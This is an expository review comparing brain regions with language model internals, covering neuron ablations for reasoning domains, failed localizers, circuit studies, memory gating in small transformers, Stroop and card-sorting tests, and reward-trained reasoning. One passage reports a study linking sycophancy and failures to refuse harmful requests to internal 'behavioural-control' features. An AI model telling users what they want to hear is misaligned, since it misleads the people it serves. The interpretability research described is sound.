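If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and its gradient is 0.4, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Replacing the 2.0 with 0.5 should cut the lead of 101 over 102 by about 0.6. A neuron's attribution is large only if it responds differently to the two sums and also influences the answer, because otherwise the activation difference or the gradient is near zero. The estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which may be wrong for large changes, so Han and colleagues later checked it by replacing activations.

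Han and colleagues calculated the attributions at the last token before the answer, added them up over all the examples in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To measure the overlap between two tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 100 neurons, these averages correspond to sharing about 23 and 6 neurons respectively. A clustering program given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into groups that largely matched the four domains.

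The difference between domains is one of degree. Even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than expected by chance, since two sets of this size drawn at random from the whole model would share only about one in a thousand. Reasoning also has no region that could be cut out of these models in one piece, because the neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the same middle and late layers, although the language neurons extend into the early ones.

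### What happened when the neurons were replaced

In the ablation experiments, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model worked on a different task. The new values were the ones those neurons would have had on the second task's alternative problem, so a small group of neurons now carried information that pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The results varied a good deal by domain:

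| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

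Language has the most clearly separate network, as it does in the brain. Whether social reasoning has its own network is doubtful, because the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

The misleading values account for much of the large losses. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top neurons for formal tasks with misleading values lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average value lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by 6.2. The contrast between domains appeared with all three methods, and this contrast supports the claim of separate networks. It weakens as the researchers include more neurons. With the top 5 per cent, the average overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, so the neurons that most clearly belong to one domain are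 few.

To see how the damage affected ordinary writing, the researchers also asked the same model why a rubber band left in a hot car behaves differently from one kept at room temperature. The model still got the physics right with its language neurons off, but it made grammatical mistakes. With its physical reasoning neurons off, it wrote fluently but reached wrong conclusions. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, though one example is little evidence of how often it occurs.

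Tasks in the same domain tend to use the same words, so the groups might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but failed at nearly everything else, usually by preferring the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its neurons showed the broad split between language and the rest but no clear divisions among the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 also represents the meanings of words about objects and feelings, vocabulary alone does not seem to produce the finer divisions. The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was, but none of the four similarity measures they used recovered the four domains nearly as well as the neurons did. Because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, age and training, the comparison can't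 show when in training the divisions form or whether the ability to reason depends on them.

Neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise because using only a few neurons for each task saves energy. Training does not penalise a language model for activating more neurons. Han and colleagues propose that the divisions in language models reduce interference instead. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, a grasp of motives and some idea of how bullets travel at the same time, and these calculations would disrupt each other if they used the same neurons. Learning would also suffer, because a change that improved the model's arithmetic could worsen its grammar. The idea is plausible and would explain why brains and models developed similar divisions, but the experiments measured the divisions without testing what caused them.

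### Sixteen models in which localizers failed

A year earlier, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) reported a much less encouraging result in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They studied 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which accept images as well as text), with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They looked for social reasoning units by comparing 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs, and for mathematics units by comparing hard addition and subtraction with easy examples. They then set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and gave the models established tests of social reasoning and mathematics.

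As controls, the researchers switched off the same number of random units and, separately, the units that had responded least. Switching off the selected units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did on any of the tests. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, switching off the least responsive units lowered scores the most. On each of the three social tests, switching off the mathematics units lowered scores more than switching off the units that the social localizer had picked out.

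Four models appear in both this study and the one by Han and colleagues, so differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement. Setting neurons to zero can't explain it by itself either, because Han and colleagues still found their pattern when they did this in one of the four shared models. They also found it in that model with the top 1 per cent of neurons, the share that Jamaa and colleagues removed. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of units and the choice of tests.

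A localizer finds units that respond more in one condition, whether or not the model uses that response. In a model, contrasting hard and easy arithmetic can also miss units that help with every addition, because they may respond equally to both conditions. The units that remain may respond to something else about the harder sums, such as larger numbers. Attribution patching compares two sums of the same difficulty to find what pushes the model towards one answer. The two studies also differ in where they took their units from. Jamaa and colleagues used the output of each layer, which is available to all later layers, so a single unit there may carry information for many kinds of task. Han and colleagues chose neurons inside a layer, where more specialised work could happen.

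The tests differed just as much. Most of Han's tasks need one short answer, and the tasks in a domain resemble each other. Jamaa and colleagues' social tests include long stories and conversations among several characters, and the model has to keep track of who has heard what before it can choose an option. Such tests draw on several abilities, so damaging units that serve memory or general problem-solving could easily lower scores more than damaging units for social reasoning. If so, both studies may be right, and the divisions that are clear in short exercises matter less in the tasks people give to models. Researchers could check this by damaging the neurons Han identified and then giving the model Jamaa's tests.

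### Complete circuits and shared machinery

Switching off part of a model can show that a task depends on that part, but not that the part can do the task alone. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* therefore looks for circuits, which are small sets of connections from the model's input to its output that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, the researchers give the model a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and replace the activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit includes all the parts that matter, the model will still rate "are" as a more likely next word than "is".

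They measure success as faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the whole model's performance, m_C is its performance with only the circuit intact, and m_0 is its performance when all the activity comes from the altered sentence. Suppose the whole model gives plural verbs 0.80 more probability than singular ones. The difference is 0.59 with only the circuit intact and −0.60 when all the activity comes from the altered sentence. Faithfulness is then (0.59 + 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.85, the minimum the study accepted.

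The study compared five tasks of formal competence, such as matching verbs to their subjects, with five of functional competence, such as tracking which box contains an apple. It used five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. If the models had a single language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should have shared many connections. The median overlap between those circuits was only 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent between the circuits for formal and functional tasks. Much of the overlap came from a backbone that appeared in every circuit and ran through all the layers. In the brain, by contrast, the same language areas respond to both grammar and word meaning.

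A second measurement supported a division more strongly. The researchers tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits worked better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type. The median scores were all low, at 0.14 or less, where 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. But when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The cluster was clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons.

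The weak overlap in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* can be reconciled with the results from Han and colleagues. A complete circuit includes everything the model needs to get from question to answer, and much of that may be routine work common to many tasks. Han's selection of the top 0.1 per cent leaves most of this out, and even in that study the divisions fade as the selection grows. The models in the circuit study were also several times smaller than Han's. Together, the studies suggest that models have some neurons that specialise by type of problem, and that these work within a lot of shared machinery.

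### A model with an artificial cortical sheet

In the brain, neurons that respond to similar things tend to lie close together, which is why a small stroke can remove one ability. The units of a transformer have no such spatial arrangement. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took a small existing model that handles text, sound and video and assigned its units positions on a flat sheet. They then trained it further to keep producing the original model's outputs while making nearby units respond alike.

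The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters for faces and speech, and localizers from human studies also found networks in it for language, multiple demand tasks and theory of mind. The researchers measured selectivity as the gap between a network's responses to two conditions relative to how much the responses vary. Selectivity was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for multiple demand and only 0.15 for theory of mind. The theory of mind figure comes from the same type of contrast that Jamaa and colleagues used, between false beliefs and false photographs. A contrast that separates units so weakly would be a poor guide to which ones to remove, which may partly explain why Jamaa and colleagues' social localizer failed.

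Topo-Omni is weaker evidence than it looks that models develop brain-like divisions by themselves, because its extra training rewarded clustering, though it did not specify which kinds of response would cluster. The paper also reports ablation experiments only for vision. Switching off the top 10 per cent of face-selective units nearly eliminated the model's ability to identify faces and left its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. For the language and reasoning networks, we know what the units respond to but not what the model would lose without them.

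### What a lesion can prove

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the logic of lesion studies on a device that engineers already understood completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip used in an early games console while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game from starting. Each transistor performs a tiny step in general operations such as adding two numbers, and one game happened to rely on a step that the others could do without. A researcher using the usual reasoning of lesion studies would wrongly conclude that a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is specific to that game.

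Han and colleagues partly answer this objection. They identified neurons using one task and measured the damage on others, so their result, unlike the Donkey Kong transistor, doesn't depend on the peculiarities of a single task. It still doesn't establish that these neurons carry out formal reasoning. Most of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, and the researchers analyzed the moment just before the model writes its answer. Neurons that only help the model choose among numbers could therefore link arithmetic with computer code without taking part in the calculation. The vocabulary checks compared the wording of the questions, so they would not have caught this.

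Negative results also need care, because if removing some units changes nothing, the model may not use them, or other units may compensate for their loss. The localizers' failure is therefore stronger evidence against the localizers than against the existence of separate networks. Jonas and Kording could tell that the conclusion was wrong because they could compare it with the chip's design. To check a conclusion about a language model this way, researchers would have to work out the steps by which a group of neurons turns 86 + 15 into 101, and none of these ablation studies attempts that.

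### Neurons for solving problems and neurons for goals

If Han and colleagues are right, training on text followed by ordinary post-training is enough to produce some of the separation between language and reasoning that Mahowald and colleagues thought developers might have to build in. This is another reason not to treat a whole language model as the counterpart of the brain's language network. But *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that if models already have this separation and still do worse at reasoning than at grammar, then the separation is not enough to make a model reason well. The tasks in that study and in Han and colleagues' study require an immediate answer, so they don't show whether a model that writes a long reasoning trace relies on the same neurons at every step.

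All the neurons and circuits described so far help a model solve a problem that someone has set. In each experiment, the researchers first decided what counted as success, then looked for the parts that helped the model achieve it. A unit that represented one of the model's own goals would have to influence what the model tries to do across many problems. To find one, researchers would need to compare cases in which a model uses the same skill for different goals.

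Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this question somewhat more directly in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They sorted the internal features of a small language model into 270 groups and examined which groups behaved unusually when models gave bad answers. They link sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and failures to refuse harmful requests to disturbances in what they call "behavioural-control systems". Such patterns might help people supervise a model, but a pattern that accompanies sycophancy could result from misjudging what the user asked for as easily as from a goal of pleasing the user.

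One of Han's social tasks is about goals. Given that Ali goes to the gym every day, the model has to identify what Ali wants. The neurons that matter for the answer help the model infer that Ali wants to exercise, and they would do the same in a model with no goals of its own.

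## Prefrontal control and how language models do on tests of it

People with damage to the prefrontal cortex often keep their skills but have trouble directing them. A patient may say that a rule has changed, yet go on applying the old one. Psychologists have spent decades measuring people's ability to direct a skill toward different goals, which the experiments on reasoning neurons did not examine. Several groups have given versions of the psychologists' tests to language models, and some have concluded from the errors that the models lack what the prefrontal cortex provides. Judging that conclusion requires an account of what the prefrontal cortex does. Neuroscientists have three influential ones, and each has a plausible counterpart in a transformer.

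### Strengthening the weaker response

Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (2001) that the prefrontal cortex holds a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and strengthens the pathways elsewhere in the brain that serve it. One of their main examples is the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of printed colour words. When the word GREEN appears in red ink, the right answer is "red", but reading is such a strong habit that people answer slowly and sometimes say "green".

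Suppose the word pathway has a strength of 3 and the colour pathway a strength of 2. Without a goal signal, "green" beats "red" by 3 to 2. If the goal of naming the ink adds 2 to the colour pathway, "red" wins by 4 to 3. The narrow lead would explain the hesitation. When the word and the ink agree, both pathways support the same answer. Reading the word aloud doesn't require a goal signal, since 3 already beats 2, and in experiments the ink colour hardly slows people's reading. If brain damage cuts the goal signal from 2 to 0.5, the colour pathway reaches only 2.5, so the person reads the word out of habit, although they can still see colours and read as well as before.

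In a transformer, an instruction in the context window can act as the goal signal. A text version of the task might describe an item as "the word GREEN in red ink" and include an instruction to name the ink colour. Before the model answers, its earlier layers add information from the instruction to the current position, which changes the query that attention compares with the keys of earlier words. Attention converts the resulting scores into shares by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If "green" scores 3 and "red" scores 2, and we ignore all other words, "red" receives 27 per cent of the attention. If the instruction adds 2 to the score for "red", its share rises to 73 per cent.

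Brains and transformers maintain goals differently. In Miller and Cohen's account, a person keeps a goal in mind only while prefrontal cells keep firing. A transformer's instructions stay in the context window as text, and the model can attend to them again for every token it writes. But its attention is divided among everything in the window, so a long document or conversation can weaken an instruction's influence without deleting it.

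### Choosing what to hold in memory

A cook who answers the phone halfway through a recipe has to remember the next step, take in the caller's message and then go back to the right place. This requires control over what enters working memory, where it goes and when it comes out. Many neuroscientists think the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia provide this control together. In their account, separate clusters of prefrontal cells act as memory slots. The basal ganglia, working through the thalamus, open a gate when a slot should take in something new or release what it holds. Otherwise the gate stays shut to protect the contents.

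Ordinary transformers have no built-in gates like these. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a transformer would learn them by itself. One of the researchers, Michael Frank, had helped develop the gating theory of the brain. The team trained small models on a text version of a task psychologists use with people.

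The task has two registers, each of which holds one symbol. At every step the model reads an instruction, the name of a register and a symbol, and has to answer whether the symbol is the same as the one now in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. If it is "ignore", the register stays as it was. In this example from the paper, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3:

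| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | 5 | different | 5 and 3 |
| 2 | store | 1 | 3 | same | 5 and 3 |
| 3 | ignore | 1 | 4 | different | 5 and 3 |
| 4 | ignore | 0 | 5 | same | 5 and 3 |

The last answer, at step 4, depends on the first instruction. If that instruction had been "ignore", register 0 would still hold symbol 4, and the answer would be "different".

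The transformer had only two layers, each with two attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side). After training on 100,000 sequences, the model that the researchers chose to study answered every question about new sequences correctly. To find out how, they used path patching, which replaces activity from one run with activity from another, as the ablations by Han and colleagues did. But here the researchers changed only one part of the attention calculation at a time.

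The keys worked as the gate into memory. In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. The researchers took the step that had filled the register and replaced only its keys, using keys from a run in which that step was marked "ignore". Attention moved away from the step every time. The queries worked as the gate out of memory. When the researchers changed the query to one for the other register, attention moved to the step that had last filled that register, and the model compared the symbol with the one stored there.

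Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more models from different random starting weights. Five answered everything correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent. Three of the five perfect models soon passed both patching tests every time, whereas some of the others passed as little as 49 per cent of the time. The imperfect models may have used a different strategy. A player who answers "same" whenever the symbol has ever been stored in that register gets 80 per cent right without tracking updates, and more elaborate shortcuts could do better. A model that gates its memory and one that relies on shortcuts would be hard to tell apart by test scores alone.

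The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to gate information when a task rewards it, but these models had learned nothing else. Traylor and colleagues did not examine a large language model, or test their own models with more than two registers or with unfamiliar symbols. They mention that another group's transformers learned a similar task with one register but had trouble with sequences unlike those in training. The transformer's gating also differs from the brain's, in which a closed gate keeps information out of a small store. A symbol that the transformer ignores stays in its context window but receives little attention.

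Karpathy's list pairs the basal ganglia with reward training. The gates that Traylor and colleagues found are a different counterpart, because they operate while the model is running.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) is much less favourable about trained language models' control over memory. It measured proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of new, as when someone recalls a previous phone number instead of the current one. As interference grew, the models' accuracy fell steadily to near zero. The paper concludes that attention provides some filtering but, unlike prefrontal gating, cannot be strengthened or redirected on demand. It treats the decline as evidence that transformers have no true top-down control.

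A limited form of control would produce the same decline. People also confuse old and new information when there is enough of it, even though they have a prefrontal cortex. The small transformers with two registers learned to disregard outdated symbols completely using the same attention mechanism, which weakens any explanation that blames the architecture alone. But their task labelled every step "store" or "ignore", while a language model reading a long report usually has to work out which figures are out of date.

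### Learning with fixed connections

The prefrontal cortex may also be where the brain learns how to learn. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems. In each, a monkey chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. At first the monkeys needed many attempts to settle on the right object. After hundreds of problems, they needed only one. If the first object they chose had food under it, they kept choosing it, and if not, they switched.

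Jane Wang and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in an artificial network in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018). The network's activity at each moment fed into its activity at the next. Over many problems, reward slowly adjusted its connections, as the researchers propose dopamine does in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers then fixed the connections and gave the network new pairs of objects. It still learned from its first choice, because its activity carried a record of what it had chosen and whether it was rewarded. The slow changes to its connections had produced this faster way of learning.

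A language model learns in a similar way from examples in its context window. Given the list "apple – blick, hammer – dax, pear – blick, saw –", a capable model will continue with "dax", even though these labels for fruit and tools are new to it and its weights don't change. As in Wang's network, slow training of the weights produced this faster kind of learning. The main difference is that language models acquire much of this ability in pretraining, by predicting text, whereas Wang's network acquired it through reward. Karpathy made much the same point when he argued that pretraining builds circuits for learning from the context window.

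If learning within a fixed network is part of what the prefrontal cortex does, a fair test should require a model to learn from feedback. Repeating a long list of digits mostly tests storage, which is easy for a system that can reread its input. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a range of classic working-memory tasks, and in most cases they scored above human norms. But models with larger memory capacity did not do better on other tests of executive function or on problem-solving. The researchers inferred that models have trouble holding back automatic responses and adapting to change. Models that write a reasoning trace often did not fully overcome these weaknesses.

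### Naming the ink

The Stroop task is the best-known test of whether someone can hold back an automatic response. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave it to leading models and found that the models failed as the lists of words grew longer. According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 91 per cent of the time on very short lists but only 15 per cent on lists of 40 words. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, also failed almost completely on the longer lists. People slow down when the words and colours disagree, but they stay accurate even on long lists. Patel, Wang and Fan concluded that the transformer's attention lacks executive control.

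Suketu Patel says in PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* that he chose the task because language models owe their success to the transformer's attention mechanism. Psychologists divide human attention into three systems, for alerting, orienting and executive control, and he wanted to know whether the models had all three. But the shared name "attention" is a weak reason to look for all three in that mechanism, since the rest of the network could contribute just as much to control.

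A model can fail this task for several reasons besides a weak goal signal, as the numbers from the earlier example illustrate. A system that has learned mainly from text might have a word pathway with a strength of 6, where a person's has 3. A normal goal signal would raise the colour pathway from 2 to 4, leaving it weaker than the word pathway. Or the model might see colours poorly. If its colour pathway starts at 0.5, the same goal signal raises it only to 2.5, which is below the normal word pathway's strength of 3. In both cases the model reads out the word even though its goal signal is intact.

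A model can also lose its place in a long list, and if it skips a word, it may give the wrong colour for every word after it. Lists on which the words and colours agree can't rule this out, because a model can get those right just by reading. Rows of coloured Xs would be a better control. If accuracy on the Xs also collapsed at 40 items, the problem would be in seeing or counting the items, not in suppressing the tendency to read.

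The results also suggest that the models have some executive control that breaks down under load, rather than none at all. They did well on short lists even when words and colours disagreed, whereas a system that could only read the words would have got every such item wrong.

### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Neuropsychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to see whether someone can drop a rule that has stopped working. The player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. The examiner says only whether each match is right, and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct answers. Continuing to sort by the old rule is called a perseverative error.

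In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave a 64-card version to three models that accept images. The rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. They showed the cards either as pictures or as written descriptions, and told the models either to answer at once or to reason step by step first. Each model took the test ten times in each of the four conditions. The scores below are the average number of rules completed. Thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 35 averaged 4.73.

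| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, immediate answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text, immediate answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pictures, reasoning first | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Text, reasoning first | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The same model, with the same weights, could therefore score far below healthy adults or slightly above them. A psychologist might have diagnosed a severe loss of flexibility from the immediate answers alone, but would have found nothing wrong from the bottom row alone.

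Even the models' worst results did not closely resemble those of a frontal patient, who typically works out the first rule and then keeps using it after it changes. When the models were shown pictures and had to answer immediately, they seldom completed even one rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 41.7 errors in this condition, but only 1.7 of them were perseverative, because it rarely found a rule to persist with. Healthy adults averaged about 7 perseverative errors, but Gemini's lower count does not show that it was more flexible.

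By March 2026, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh had given a newer set of ten models three tests from neuropsychology, including an expanded version of card sorting (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026). The easy version had three possible rules, and the hard version added the background colour of the card as a fourth. A rule counted as complete after five correct answers in a row. Each completed rule scored 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, an unfinished rule scored zero, and the final score was the average over all the rules. Even a very good player can't expect a score of 1, because the first guess after an unannounced rule change will usually be wrong. Taking six guesses for each rule would give 5/6, or 0.83.

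The models could see all their earlier moves and the feedback on them. The fairest comparison is therefore with people who could see the same record, and 11 people took the test in this way:

| Player | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.859 | 0.825 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.806 |
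| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.108 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.071 |

The best models did about as well as people in every version. Grok 4.1 Fast matched people when it read descriptions of the cards but failed almost completely when it saw pictures of them. The rules were identical, so the failure must have come from getting the information from pictures or reasoning about it afterwards, not simply from an inability to switch between rules.

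### Finding tokens in boxes

The second of the three tests measures spatial working memory. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes until they find it. The token then moves to a box that has not yet held it, and the search repeats until every box has held it. Opening a box that has already held the token, or reopening one just found empty, is an avoidable error. Haznitrama and colleagues calculate the score by multiplying the share of tokens found by the share of guesses without avoidable errors. A player who finds every token but makes avoidable errors on a quarter of the guesses scores 0.75.

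People averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had a record of their earlier moves. On the hard text version, with 12 boxes and two kinds of token, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored a perfect 1.000. When the same information came only as pictures, GPT-5 scored 0.631. Its score rose to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text added no new information about the boxes.

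Haznitrama and colleagues infer that people struggle to remember information, whereas models struggle to work with information they already have. Their breakdown of the errors supports this for the stronger models, which mostly lost track of the boxes. Weaker models often made more basic errors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.005 on the hard picture version, and on average 83 of its 144 guesses named a box that did not exist. Such errors are weak evidence of how well a model can pursue a goal.

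The results also varied between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs. With so few runs, an apparent deficit may be partly due to chance.

Reasoning at length didn't always help with tasks that involve control, either. In the third test, the player completes a pattern in a grid of shapes or strings of characters. On the multiple-choice text version, the four models whose reasoning the researchers could turn off did better with it off. When the models reasoned at length, the wrong options seemed more likely to mislead them. In the study by Hao and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning had greatly improved results on card sorting.

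### "It fails like a frontal patient"

A language model's failure on the card-sorting test does not by itself show that the model lacks anything like a prefrontal cortex. People with prefrontal damage fail the test, but such damage is not the only cause of poor performance. People with schizophrenia, for example, do worse on card sorting without having had a frontal lesion. Neuropsychologists can still learn something from a patient's poor score because they can check that the patient sees the cards and understands the instructions, and they can compare the score with those of many people who have the same kind of brain.

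Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that a test standardised on one population needs to be validated again before it is used on another. One way to validate a test is to see whether it predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. Across their ten models, scores on the hard text version of card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with scores on a separate test of switching between tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. The average score on the three neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. The three tests together may therefore measure general ability more than any particular kind of control.

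GLM 4.5V comes closest to the classic frontal pattern. On the hard text version, it found the first rule in fewer than seven guesses on average and never drifted from a rule once it had found it. But it chose a rule that the feedback had already excluded 68 per cent of the time when there was one to avoid, and it completed only three of the eight rules. A clinician might well suspect frontal damage in a person with these figures. On the easy version, the same model chose an excluded rule only 2 per cent of the time and scored 0.773, so the errors it made when a fourth rule was added can't be due to a missing part.

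A defender of the argument could fairly reply that frontal patients also manage simple tasks and fail on harder ones. But the claim would then be that the model has some capacity for control that fails under load, which the Stroop results also suggest. To find out why it fails, developers would have to look at the model's training, its handling of long inputs and the form of the test.

*Position* (2026) offers another explanation for why language models lack some prefrontal abilities. It argues that AI needs a memory like the one the hippocampus provides, and that current models show little inhibition or task-switching because, without lasting memory of events, they have little need for either. They can plan well within the context window, but a year-long project broken into daily tasks would require them to set goals and filter out distractions over a much longer period. The good card-sorting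 scores are evidence against the claim that today's models show little task-switching, but they don't contradict the point about long projects, because the whole card-sorting test fits in the context window.

The most direct way to test whether a language model has a counterpart of the prefrontal cortex would be to change its internal activity. Researchers could search for units that carry the current rule or instruction, replace their activity with activity from a run under a different rule, and check whether the model then applies its skills to the wrong goal. Traylor and colleagues did something close to this in a transformer with four attention heads. If the same experiment worked in a large model, it would be much better evidence than a resemblance between the model's mistakes and those of a patient with prefrontal damage.

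### Passing a famous test

A good score can also mislead, because a person or model that has memorized a puzzle's solution doesn't need to plan it. In *Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023), Vazquez tested a GPT model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The model's solutions were close to the shortest possible, and Vazquez took this as a sign that it might be developing executive functions. But the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, and its solution appears in many textbooks and web pages, so the model may have memorized it.

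Haznitrama and colleagues named the card-sorting test in their instructions to the models, listed the features that might matter, and explained that a wrong answer could mean the rule had changed. Patients with frontal lobe damage don't get this warning in a clinic, and noticing the change is much of what makes the test difficult. The 11 human participants also knew that the rule would change, so the comparison between people and models is fair, but both took an easier test than the clinical one.

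Hao and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by disguising the card-sorting test. In their version, the player classifies alien planetary systems by the shape of an orbit, the gases in an atmosphere and the number of moons, but the logic is the same. As with the cards, the models did badly when they answered at once and well when they reasoned first. Their success therefore doesn't depend on recognising the cards, although a model could still have learned from its training text that the rules tend to change in games of this kind.

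Hao and colleagues also asked models to play patients with impaired flexibility. The models produced patterns of errors that fit the role, and the researchers suggest that the models' architecture for switching between rules may resemble the brain's. This is a weak inference, because a healthy actor who had read descriptions of frontal patients could also imitate their errors. The result is another reason not to diagnose a model from its mistakes, since changing the instructions is enough to produce them.

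The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require players to discover hidden rules by trial and error, suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 would find card sorting easy. But passing such a test would not show how well they manage longer and less orderly work. In 1991, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal injuries who did well on many standard tests but could not organise a simple set of errands in a shopping street. They broke rules, left errands undone and used their time badly. A comparable test for an AI agent would be a week of ordinary office work with frequent interruptions, in which it had to switch tasks and return to the first without a reminder.

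## Adding the brain parts that language models are said to lack

Developers can build the part they think a language model lacks and see whether the model improves, rather than diagnosing it from its errors. In 2020, Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio published *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*, and Karpathy later used his list of brain regions to explain what AI developers still had to do. Several groups have now built parts modelled on regions listed as missing.

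Better scores alone don't show that imitating the brain helped, because adding a new part usually brings other changes, such as more computing time for each answer or different training. Before crediting the brain-like feature, researchers need to compare the new system with one that lacks only that feature.

### How reward produces a reasoning trace

Karpathy likened the reasoning trace to the prefrontal cortex, but it did not come from neuroscience. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google found that language models solved more problems when they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next token, but it can build on what it has already written. To multiply 317 by 24, it can write that 317 × 20 is 6340 and that 317 × 4 is 1268, and then it only has to add the two.

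Developers later used reward to make models do this reliably. As Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, they reward a pretrained model when the text it writes leads to the correct answer. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on groups of attempts at the same problem. An attempt earned 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The training program then compared it with the rest of its group:

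advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. Training changes the weights to make every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

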